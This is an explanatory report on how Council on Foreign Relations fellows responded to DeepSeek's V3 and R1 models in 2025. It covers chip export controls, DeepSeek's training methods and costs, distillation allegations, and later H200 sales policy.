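# How the Council on Foreign Relations' Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program responded to DeepSeek in 2025

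## What did DeepSeek release, and who at the Council responded?

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is an American foreign policy think tank and membership organization that publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Its Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program studies how technology changes the balance of power between states. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) company little known outside the field, drew worldwide attention with two models that came close to the best American ones and apparently cost far less to build. Over the next five months the program's director, Adam Segal, and several other CFR fellows commented on what this meant for the United States, especially for its restrictions on selling advanced American chips to China.

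They wrote only five items, four of them during a ten-day stretch when basic facts about DeepSeek were still in dispute.

### The company and its models

DeepSeek grew out of its parent company, High-Flyer Capital Management, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, who cofounded High-Flyer in 2015, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and runs it. High-speed trading rewards firms for getting the most performance out of their computers, so High-Flyer already had data centers and engineers who knew how to tune them, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. By mid-2022, High-Flyer had acquired more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced AI chips in the world. Only four other companies in China had that many, all of them major technology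 firms.

In CFR's podcast episode *DeepSeek Upends AI Competition, With Adam Segal*, Segal described DeepSeek as a data analytics project that the fund had set up to support its trading. Liang, however, said in a 2023 interview that CSIS cites that DeepSeek's purpose was research toward artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can handle any intellectual task a person can.

Nvidia's AI chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, which requires many simple calculations at once, and AI models need the same kind of arithmetic on a very large scale. "Compute" means the processing power used to train or run a model. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs that pass results to one another, so its speed depends on how fast each chip calculates and how fast it exchanges data with the others. The American export rules restricted chips based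 on these two properties.

DeepSeek released V3, the first of its two models, on December 26, 2024. V3 is a general-purpose language model that answers questions directly. DeepSeek (2024) reported that it has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts to determine how the model responds. Only 37 billion of them are active at any one time. V3 is a "mixture of experts", meaning that the network contains many separate blocks and a routing step picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). V3 therefore does far less arithmetic per token than its total size would suggest. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens.

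R1 followed on January 20, 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in written steps before it answers. DeepSeek (2025) described it as "on par" with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on mathematics, programming and reasoning tasks. This was the company's own assessment, though CSIS reached a similar view of how DeepSeek's models compared with American ones.

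Both models are open-weight, which means that DeepSeek published their trained parameters, or weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the models. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, a permissive software license that allows commercial use. It also released six smaller models distilled from R1, meaning that they were trained on R1's outputs. The CFR fellows usually say "open source", as DeepSeek does, although strictly that term would also cover things like the training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept the weights of their leading models private.

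Most people encountered DeepSeek through its chatbot app, which ran on V3 and launched on January 15, free and without advertising (DeepSeek, 2025). Commentary from late January often conflates the app, V3 and R1, which causes some confusion, particularly about cost. The widely reported training figure of about $6 million is for V3, not R1.

### The market reaction

On Monday, January 27, a week after R1 and a month after V3, investors sold technology shares heavily. By then DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Reuters reported that Nvidia's shares fell just under 17%, wiping out $593 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss for any company in Wall Street history, and that the Nasdaq index fell 3.1% (*DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*, Hawaii Tribune-Herald). Fortune's *DeepSeek what it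 means for tech stocks* (2025) reported that other companies in the chip business also fell, including Broadcom, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and its supplier ASML. The Stanford scholar Charles Mok, in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, put Nvidia's recovery the next day at about 9%.

Investors had priced Nvidia on the assumption that better AI would require ever more of its best chips. Days earlier, Trump had announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan by OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle to build AI infrastructure. If a Chinese newcomer could match the leading American models with fewer and weaker chips, perhaps the industry did not need all that hardware, and perhaps Washington's export rules, which had not prevented such a model, did not work.

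### The chip rules up to January 2025

The first package of AI chip controls dates from October 7, 2022. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said the package was meant to limit China's ability to buy or make certain high-end chips with military uses. The rule covered an AI chip only if it exceeded thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data.

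This barred Nvidia from selling China the A100 and its successor, the H100. American officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the V100, a much slower design from 2017. They also assumed Nvidia would need several years to build a chip that stayed under one of the two limits.

It took far less because, as CSIS explains, Nvidia builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses that it can blow after manufacture to switch off defective parts. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to lower their interconnect speed below the threshold, leaving their processing power unchanged. It could legally ship the resulting chip, the A800, to China. The H800, a similar version of the H100, needed only minor re-engineering. According to its paper on V3, DeepSeek trained the model on H800s.

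Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022. It did not change the thresholds to cover the A800 and H800 as well until October 2023. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that the revision also tightened the limits on chipmaking equipment, and that the bureau conceded its original rules had let China buy chips close to the cutting edge for training AI. Nvidia disclosed more than $9 billion in sales to China for the twelve months to the end of October 2023. That total includes chips with little use in AI, so it is only an upper limit on what Chinese AI companies could have bought legally from Nvidia before the gap closed.

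More semiconductor controls on China followed in early December 2024. Then, on January 13, 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a much broader regulation on AI "diffusion", here meaning the spread of the technology to other countries. (Segal also uses the word for the spread of AI through an economy, which is a different matter.) The program's own blog had an explainer out the same day, CFR's *What to Know About the New U.S. AI Diffusion Policy* (2025), and its account of the rule runs roughly as follows:

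- Eighteen close allies and partners, such as Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could go on buying chips with few restrictions.
- Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, could expect a refusal.
- Everyone else faced limits. A country in this middle group could import up to 50,000 advanced chips, or more if the companies building data centers there met strict security standards. Small orders, up to 1,700 H100s, did not count toward the cap.
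- Chinese companies had been renting American chips through data centers in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, and the rule tried to end that.
- Exporting the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would require a license. Open-weight models were exempt.

The exemption made practical sense because restricting closed models at a given level of compute achieves little once a good open model exists at that level. The threshold would therefore rise as open models improved.

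The diffusion rule cannot have affected V3 or R1. V3 was already out when the rule appeared, R1 came out a week later, and companies did not have to comply until May 15, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing ICs* (2025). DeepSeek's success can be evidence only about the 2022 and 2023 rules. Segal also treated the diffusion rule's effects as still to come, although in both of his interviews he called it an executive order when it was a Commerce Department regulation.

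### The fellows

CFR takes no institutional positions, and its blog posts carry a notice saying so. The views on DeepSeek were therefore those of individual fellows, who do not all belong to the same part of the organization.

Two of the commenters belong to the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program. Segal, its director, is a political scientist who has written books on Chinese technology firms and on conflict in cyberspace. Kat Duffy is its senior fellow for digital and cyberspace policy. CFR's *Kat Duffy* describes a career mostly in human rights and technology, with some earlier work at the State Department. By June 2026, CFR's *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program* listed two more experts, Jim Baker and Tony Oweke, who did not contribute to the DeepSeek commentary.

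Sebastian Elbaum, a professor of computer science at the University of Virginia, came to CFR for a ten-month sabbatical as its first technologist in residence. He was the only computer scientist among the fellows who commented. He worked closely with the program, and he and Segal had already written a piece in November 2024 on AI priorities for the next administration. But the program's page does not list him among its experts, and CFR's *Sebastian Elbaum* gives his later title as adjunct senior fellow for emerging computing technologies, so it seems fairest to call him a CFR fellow who often wrote with the program.

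The remaining three come from elsewhere in CFR. Rush Doshi directs its China Strategy Initiative, Sebastian Mallaby is a senior fellow for international economics, and Michael Horowitz is a senior fellow for technology and innovation, though CFR said when it appointed Horowitz that he would also contribute to the program's work.

Three of the six had recently served in the administration that wrote the chip controls. Doshi was on the National Security Council staff from 2021 to 2024, where CFR says he coordinated policy on China and Taiwan. He was there for both the original rule and its revision. Horowitz was a deputy assistant secretary of defense from 2022 to 2024, according to the 21st Century China Center's *Michael Horowitz*. Segal was a senior advisor at the State Department from April 2023 to June 2024. He was there only for the revision, and CFR's *Adam Segal* describes his main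 task as leading work on an international strategy for cyberspace and digital policy.

None of the three worked at the Commerce Department, which issued the chip rules, but they were judging a policy of the administration they had served in, and all three were reluctant to call it a failure. Their service may have influenced their view that it was too early to do so. That doesn't make them wrong, and they presumably knew more than most people about how the controls worked.

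### The commentary

In order of date, the five items are:

- **January 29, 2025:** Segal records an interview with the China scholar Elizabeth Economy for a podcast of the Hoover Institution (2025), a think tank at Stanford. They discuss DeepSeek at the start and then spend most of the time on Chinese hacking.
- **January 31:** CFR's president, Michael Froman (2025), in *DeepSeek*, collects short statements from Elbaum, Duffy, Mallaby, Segal, Horowitz and Doshi.
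- **February 3:** Segal talks to James Lindsay for 33 minutes on *The President's Inbox*, a CFR podcast. This is the fullest statement of his views on DeepSeek.
- **February 7:** CFR's *The President's Inbox Recap* (2025) condenses that conversation into three points.
- **June 13:** Segal and Elbaum publish an essay, Foreign Affairs' *What If China Wins the AI Race?* (2025), which urges Washington to prepare for the possibility of finishing second.

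Froman's round-up appears to end with a policy recommendation that the United States use openness as a weapon, protect its intellectual property and avoid "knee-jerk protectionism". Froman then reveals that DeepSeek's model wrote that paragraph. It comes straight after Doshi's statement with no marked break, so a hurried reader could easily take it for Doshi's opinion or Froman's.

The recap makes Segal sound more critical of the chip rules than he was. Its second point is that the controls are encouraging China to innovate. Segal did say that, but the recap omits that he also thought they were "having an impact". The podcast transcript is the better guide where the two differ.

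The June essay differs in kind from the other four. Segal and Elbaum had several months to think before writing it, and they treat DeepSeek as one of several Chinese companies, alongside Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Tencent. They discuss what the United States should do if Chinese models become as good or as popular as American ones.

DeepSeek released more models later in 2025, but the program seems to have published nothing specifically about them. Its blog, *Net Politics*, showed no post on them in December 2025, and neither Segal's nor Elbaum's CFR publication list has a title about them. Segal's list is incomplete (it omits the June essay), so he may have commented on them in passing somewhere.

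## How did the fellows explain the models' low cost and strong results?

Sebastian Elbaum, the one computer scientist among the fellows, gave the only technical explanation in Froman's round-up. He thought the shortage of good chips had produced some of DeepSeek's gains by forcing its engineers to optimize. He highlighted their use of reinforcement learning "without human intervention" and of low-level programming to get around limited bandwidth. Outsiders can check these claims against the long papers DeepSeek published on both models. The claim about programming holds up well, but "without human intervention" fits an experimental model called R1-Zero better than it fits R1 itself.

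### Programming around slow connections

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that the H800 has the H100's computing power but less bandwidth (interconnect speed). V3's design made this a serious handicap. Nearly every layer of V3 has 256 expert blocks, and each token uses eight of them. The model is too large for one GPU, so DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight machines, and each token's data had to be sent to its experts and back. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the resulting ratio of computation to communication at about one to one, so without countermeasures the GPUs would have spent roughly as long moving data as calculating.

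DeepSeek's engineers did several things about it:

- They wrote a scheduling algorithm, DualPipe, that lets GPUs calculate on one batch of data while another batch is in transit.
- They allowed each token to visit at most four machines. The links between machines carried 50 gigabytes a second and the links inside a machine 160, so a token crossed the slow link once per machine and then fanned out over the fast ones.
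- They set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units just to move data, and customized that code in PTX, an instruction language that sits below Nvidia's usual programming tools. This is presumably what Elbaum had in mind.
- They ran the heaviest calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed and also shrinks some of the data in transit. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version.

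DeepSeek gave up 20 of each chip's processing units, about 15% of the total, and asked chipmakers to build separate hardware for the job. This supports Elbaum's remark that using better chips would have been easier.

It is harder to say how much of the efficiency came from scarcity. The slowest link was the network between machines, a problem for anyone who spreads a model's experts over many machines. Eight-bit arithmetic also helps on unrestricted chips, and Patel and colleagues say leading American labs had used it for some time. Scarcity probably explains the communication code better than it explains the other efficiency gains.

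### Reinforcement learning, with and without people

In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and training adjusts it toward those that earn a reward. Developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on good sample answers, many of them written by people. Then they reward it using a second model trained on human preferences. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sets out the procedure:

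1. The engineers took V3's base version, before any fine-tuning, and gave it questions with a fixed instruction to write out its reasoning first and its answer second.
2. At each training step the model produced 16 answers to each of 32 questions.
3. A program scored every answer. For mathematics it compared the final result with the known one, and for code it ran tests. A second reward, with equal weight, went to answers in the required format. Nothing scored the quality of the reasoning itself.
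4. The program then compared each score with the other 15 for the same question, using Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where rᵢ is the reward for answer i.
5. Training made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, with limits on how far the model could move at once.

Suppose all 16 answers have the correct format, but only four are right. Those four score 1 and the other twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the scores don't differ and the model can't learn from them, so the method needs problems that the model solves only some of the time. The method also uses less compute than the more common one, which trains an additional model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is likely to score.

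R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the majority answer over repeated attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest level of another mathematics benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. The answers also grew longer. The word "wait" hardly appeared early in training but became frequent after step 8,000, as the model increasingly went back over its own work. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed version in *Nature*, gives the same AIME results.

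Nobody showed R1-Zero how to reason or graded its attempts by hand, but people had written most of the questions and answers. V3's base training had also included a lot of worked mathematics and code.

But R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four stages and tested each one. AlpacaEval, in the last column, uses another AI model to judge answers to general requests.

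| Version | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of edited examples | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning, mainly on reasoning | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, final | Reinforcement learning with added rewards for helpfulness and safety | 79.8 | 87.6 |

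At the first stage, human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then imitated their versions to produce more, and annotators checked the results. At the third stage, annotators verified reasoning that a model had written for tasks such as creative writing. DeepSeek acknowledges that it relied on human annotation wherever it had no reliable automatic reward.

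The edited examples at first made R1 much worse at mathematics, and the finished model beat R1-Zero on the AIME by only two points. The extra stages mostly made R1 a model that people would want to use. DeepSeek automated much of that work too, using V3 instead of human raters to judge the 66,000 pairs of answers behind the helpfulness reward. Elbaum was right about where the reasoning ability came from, but "without human intervention" is too strong for R1 as a whole.

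### Did a model write the problems?

Sebastian Mallaby described the excitement of machine learning scientists he had met at a dinner. He said DeepSeek had trained its model on reasoning problems that a model had generated, which might have ended the shortage of good training material.

Mallaby seems to have confused problems with solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* lists about 26,000 mathematics questions from exams and competitions, 17,000 programming contest problems, 8,000 bugs from real software projects and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Only part of a 15,000-question logic set was synthetic. Models did write the roughly 600,000 reasoning solutions used at the third stage, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. Models also wrote test cases for thousands of programming problems. Mallaby could hardly have checked this in January. During peer review, DeepSeek clarified what data it had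 used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, published that September.

The distinction matters for his conclusion because developers whose models can write their own solutions no longer need people to produce worked examples, but they still need hard questions whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs for this reason, and it said that dependable rewards are difficult to build for writing.

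### What the $6 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates the famous cost figure by multiplying DeepSeek's total H800 chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
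| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training would take about 54 days of continuous work on the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used, which is consistent with the company's report that it took less than two months. R1 added only $294,000 to the cost on the same basis, a figure that DeepSeek did not publish until September 2025.

DeepSeek disclosed that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total covers only an assumed rent for GPUs, so it also leaves out salaries and what the company actually paid for its hardware.

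On CFR's podcast, Segal tried to correct the impression that DeepSeek had built a leading model for $6 million. He said that the figure covered only "the last stage of the training" and that the full investment was "three hundred times more", about $1.3 billion. He added that DeepSeek probably had 50,000 Nvidia GPUs. His description of the $6 million is wrong as stated, because the sum covers every stage of the final run, and 96% of it went to pre-training, the first stage. His ratio is also too high, since $1.3 billion is about 217 times $6 million, or 233 times the exact figure.

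Segal's numbers come from SemiAnalysis. A summary on the website OODA Loop puts the firm's estimate of DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.3 billion. The analysis itself now puts it at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to run them. SemiAnalysis presumably revised the number. Segal may have taken his ratio from one version and his total from another, since $1.6 billion would be 287 times the cost of the V3 run.

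Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, but cautioned that this did not mean 50,000 H100s. They believed roughly 10,000 were H100s and 10,000 were H800s, with many H20s, a weaker model, on order. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. Segal said DeepSeek was "using many more chips" for this system than people had thought, but the V3 run used 2,048, about 4% of the estimated total.

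A company's total spending and the cost of one training run are different quantities. The servers last for years and do many other jobs, so dividing one figure by the other is almost useless for judging how efficiently DeepSeek trained V3. Segal is still right that someone with $10 million could not have repeated what DeepSeek did.

Another company's training run is a better comparison for judging V3's efficiency. Patel and colleagues say Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train, which makes V3 several times cheaper, not hundreds of times. They also cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year. Much of V3's saving therefore followed the existing trend, though they credit DeepSeek with being the first to achieve that quality at that cost.

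### Distillation, from a common practice to a case for sanctions

DeepSeek may also have kept its costs low by distilling its rivals' models. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, passes on some of that model's abilities without the expense of developing them. DeepSeek openly did this with its own models. It distilled small models from R1 and used an early internal version of R1 to help train V3. When DeepSeek tested distillation on an older model, the model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 74.6% to 83.2%.

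OpenAI accused DeepSeek of also distilling OpenAI's models by asking them questions and training on the answers. Segal told his podcast audience that the practice broke OpenAI's terms of use but seemed "fairly widely used in the field". In January 2025, Michael Horowitz went further and treated it as fact that DeepSeek had built on the outputs of closed models like OpenAI's.

The evidence on R1 is mixed. Patel and colleagues thought some of the training data came from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek concedes that the web pages it collected for V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but denies deliberately adding such text in pre-training. It also told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI platform Hugging Face, said in Scientific American that he could not be completely sure of this, but that other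 labs' replication attempts suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without those examples. That seems the strongest point in DeepSeek's favor, but it concerns reasoning and leaves open whether OpenAI's outputs helped with other abilities.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic made more specific allegations in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing three Chinese labs of extracting abilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Fortune (2026) described this as an alleged violation of "corporate law", but Anthropic made the narrower claim that the labs had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Like Segal, Anthropic called distillation widely used, and it added that the method itself was legitimate. It objected to competitors using false accounts to copy a model they had no permission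 to use.

By April 2026, when DeepSeek released its V4 model, the tone at CFR had hardened. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Horowitz attributed all the accounts and all 16 million interactions to DeepSeek. That is a mistake. Anthropic gives these figures for each lab:

| Lab | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
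| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were about 1% of the total, and Anthropic did not divide the accounts by lab. Still, 150,000 is nearly a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, and Anthropic said DeepSeek had Claude write out step-by-step reasoning and grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. But this gives little support to the claim by Chris McGuire, another CFR fellow, in the same article that distilling American models saved DeepSeek "hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars". He may have been counting other companies' models too, since OpenAI and Google had made similar accusations, but he did not show how he arrived at the sum.

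Jessica Brandt, CFR's senior fellow for technology and national security, argued in that article that labs running such campaigns faced few real consequences and that the American companies could not retaliate alone. She proposed that Washington consider sanctions to cut the labs off from American financial markets and dollar transactions. She also suggested adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organizations subject to trade restrictions, which would discourage cloud providers and chip sellers from doing business with them. She wanted the United States to persuade other governments to treat distillation as industrial espionage. The White House had formally accused Chinese actors of these campaigns the day before V4 came out, so the administration was already looking for ways to respond.

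Her proposals are compatible with Segal's remark only if officials can separate the fraud from distillation itself. Anthropic's evidence of fake accounts and coordinated traffic offers one way to do that. A rule against all distillation would also cover much of what American labs do with their own models. If officials choose whom to sanction by the scale of the extraction, Anthropic's figures put MiniMax and Moonshot well ahead of DeepSeek.

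## Did DeepSeek show that chip export controls had failed?

The United States had restricted AI chip sales to China for a little over two years when V3 came out, and critics of the controls concluded that the policy had failed. None of the CFR fellows said so in January 2025. By April 2026, Sebastian Mallaby, who had at first supported the controls, said they had failed. He argued the point on a CFR podcast with his colleague Chris McGuire, who had worked on the controls in the Biden White House.

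### The case for waiting

In Froman's round-up, Rush Doshi sorted the reactions into two camps. The "downplayers" suspected that DeepSeek had a covert supply of advanced GPUs. They thought the controls were having an effect and would continue to, because future AI would need more compute. The "hypers" thought that DeepSeek had really innovated, and that it had obtained GPUs despite the rules, found ways to need fewer, or probably both. They also saw AI as a commodity that competitors can soon copy, which would make export controls a mistake.

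The two camps disagree mainly about whether more compute will keep producing better AI. Both allow that DeepSeek may have had chips it wasn't supposed to have, so proof of a hidden stockpile would not settle the disagreement.

Doshi was closer to those who downplayed DeepSeek. He thought the company had almost certainly benefited from enforcement loopholes that Washington could in theory close. He called it premature to weaken the controls and said the full facts might even favor strengthening them.

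Michael Horowitz expected less of the controls. They "generally just buy you time", he wrote, and a country has to use that time to extend its lead through investment. On this view, a good Chinese model doesn't prove that the controls failed, but it raises the question of how much time they gained, which Horowitz didn't estimate.

Adam Segal called a verdict "premature" in his Hoover Institution interview and repeated on CFR's podcast that it was too early to tell. He had four reasons:

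- Controls on hardware take a while to work. (Companies keep the chips they already own, so a ban mostly affects the next round of purchases.)
- The Biden administration had closed some loopholes only at the end of its term.
- Chips matter for using AI widely as well as for training it. Segal borrowed this from Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who argues that Americans pay too much attention to breakthroughs and too little to how a technology spreads through an economy. Electricity changed warfare through its many ordinary uses, Segal said, and not through "electric ray guns".
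- DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had named access to chips as the company's biggest constraint.

Liang's complaint is decent evidence that the controls hindered DeepSeek, but it doesn't show by how much. Later events weakened the point about loopholes. Segal was thinking partly of the diffusion rule's limits on renting chips abroad, which the Trump administration never enforced. He had warned, though, that nobody knew what Trump would do with the rule.

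### What DeepSeek could legally buy

Much of the early argument ran together chips that Nvidia had sold to China legally and chips that it could not have.

| Nvidia chip | Legal to sell to China? | What DeepSeek and High-Flyer reportedly had |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | Until October 2022 | More than 10,000 by mid-2022 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 2,048 for the V3 run; about 10,000 in all by SemiAnalysis's estimate |
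| H100 | Not after October 2022 | About 10,000 by SemiAnalysis's estimate |
| H20 | Until April 2025, and again from July | Many on order in early 2025 |

If DeepSeek bought its H800s before the October 2023 revision, the V3 run broke no American rule. Doshi's phrase about enforcement doesn't fit that case, because officials had set the threshold in the wrong place. If SemiAnalysis is right about the H100s, someone probably evaded the controls, but DeepSeek's account of how it trained V3 doesn't depend on those chips.

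V3 is therefore evidence about the 2022 rule, but rather weak evidence about the stricter rule that replaced it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* says the full controls began only in October 2023. It also argues that they serve more to limit China's total training compute than to stop any single project.

DeepSeek's success shows that the 2022 rule failed to keep one well-equipped Chinese lab from coming close to the best American models. To judge whether the rule slowed China down, one would need to know what DeepSeek would have built with as many H100s as it wanted, and how many other Chinese labs would have kept pace with it.

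Chris Miller tried to work out such an alternative history for chipmaking in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*. A sale that fell through would have given SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at least one extreme ultraviolet machine, which prints the finest circuits, in 2019. Miller thinks SMIC would probably have bought many more and could have become the second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, behind TSMC, though much of this is guesswork.

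### Do the controls make China more innovative?

Segal's host, James Lindsay, asked about the critics' argument that the controls were pushing China to get better at the very thing in which the United States wanted to stay ahead. Segal conceded that there was "a grain of truth" in this. Chinese professors used to do theoretical research and look down on working with companies, he said, but the controls had put them under great pressure to support what companies were doing. He said state laboratories were building similar ties, and he expected these changes to make China more innovative in the long term.

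CFR's recap turns the concession into a heading, "U.S. export controls are encouraging China to innovate." It replaces the example of the universities with DeepSeek's efficient software and ends with Lindsay's proverb as though it were the lesson of the conversation. It quotes Segal on the changes in the Chinese system but omits the "grain of truth" that came just before. It does mention that a lack of chips had made models harder to build in the usual way.

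John Villasenor had already made the stronger version of the argument in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). He suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers there were learning to do more with limited compute, and that overly broad rules cost American companies sales abroad.

RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary first published in The Wire China, argued instead for smarter controls. Its reply to critics like Villasenor is that efficiency gains are a normal part of AI development and that leading American companies pursue them too. Scarce compute may encourage such gains, but it also means engineers can run fewer experiments and have less room to scale up whatever works.

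RAND seems to have the better case on efficiency. American labs had adopted some of the same techniques as DeepSeek, such as 8-bit arithmetic, without an export ban forcing them to. But this doesn't answer Segal's point about universities, and closer ties between professors and companies could outlast the controls. Segal gave no figures for the change. Beijing had also been pushing for technological self-reliance for years before 2022, so it is hard to say how much the controls added.

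### From a leaky ban to licensed sales

Segal was more critical by June 2025. He and Sebastian Elbaum wrote in their Foreign Affairs essay that the controls had been less effective at keeping advanced chips out of China than many policymakers and analysts expected. Beijing had used shell companies and stockpiles to get around the controls and had accelerated its own chip programs, while Chinese firms had learned to get more out of the hardware they had.

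This is a narrower claim than "the controls failed", because a ban that some chips get past can still leave Chinese companies with far fewer chips than they want. Segal and Elbaum did not recommend lifting or tightening the controls.

Meanwhile the rules kept changing:

- **April 2025:** The Trump administration blocked the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within Biden's limits.
- **May 2025:** The Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule and promised a replacement.
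- **July 2025:** The administration allowed H20 sales again, but Beijing then refused some of the imports.
- **December 8, 2025:** Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.
- **January 13, 2026:** The Commerce Department published the regulation for these sales. It raised the limit on a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP) about thirteenfold, to 21,000. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with.

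The H200 decision came partly from a fear that Huawei was becoming a real competitor to Nvidia, which would make the ban pointless. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published that December, McGuire used the two companies' own product plans to argue the opposite. He deliberately assumed generous production figures for Huawei, including twice the highest public estimate for 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
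|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips (generous case) | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia AI chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In this scenario, the number of chips Huawei makes rises from 18% of Nvidia's output to 40%, but Huawei still falls behind in computing power because the gap in chip quality grows. McGuire estimated that Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, was even due to have less processing power than its predecessor. McGuire attributed this to the controls on chipmaking equipment, which had left SMIC stuck with an older manufacturing process.

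His figures are a strong argument that Huawei could not soon replace Nvidia. As evidence that "the controls are working", they mostly concern the ban on equipment. They are little evidence of how well the ban on finished chips was working, because he compared what the two companies make rather than what Chinese labs can get, which could also include imported, smuggled and rented chips.

McGuire also disliked the January regulation. It let Nvidia send China up to half as many of each type of chip as it shipped to American customers. Nvidia had to certify that the sales would not delay any American order and that Chinese buyers would keep the chips away from the military. McGuire argued in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that a strict reading of these conditions would block most sales, while a loose one would let through about a million H200s and protect nothing. That many H200s would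 have increased the compute China installed in 2026 by 250%, compared with relying on Chinese chips alone.

Sales never reached that scale. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Chinese import licenses in August. Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

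Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that Nvidia made $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China in the third quarter and then stopped shipping there. If each chip cost $25,000, those sales covered fewer than 100,000 H200s, about a tenth of the number McGuire had feared.

Beijing seems to have done much of the restricting. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says China had been refusing most H200 deliveries, and cites the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, who thinks Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips. In December, McGuire had called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain something better. That now looks doubtful, since Beijing still let in very little when Washington made a better offer.

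### McGuire against Mallaby

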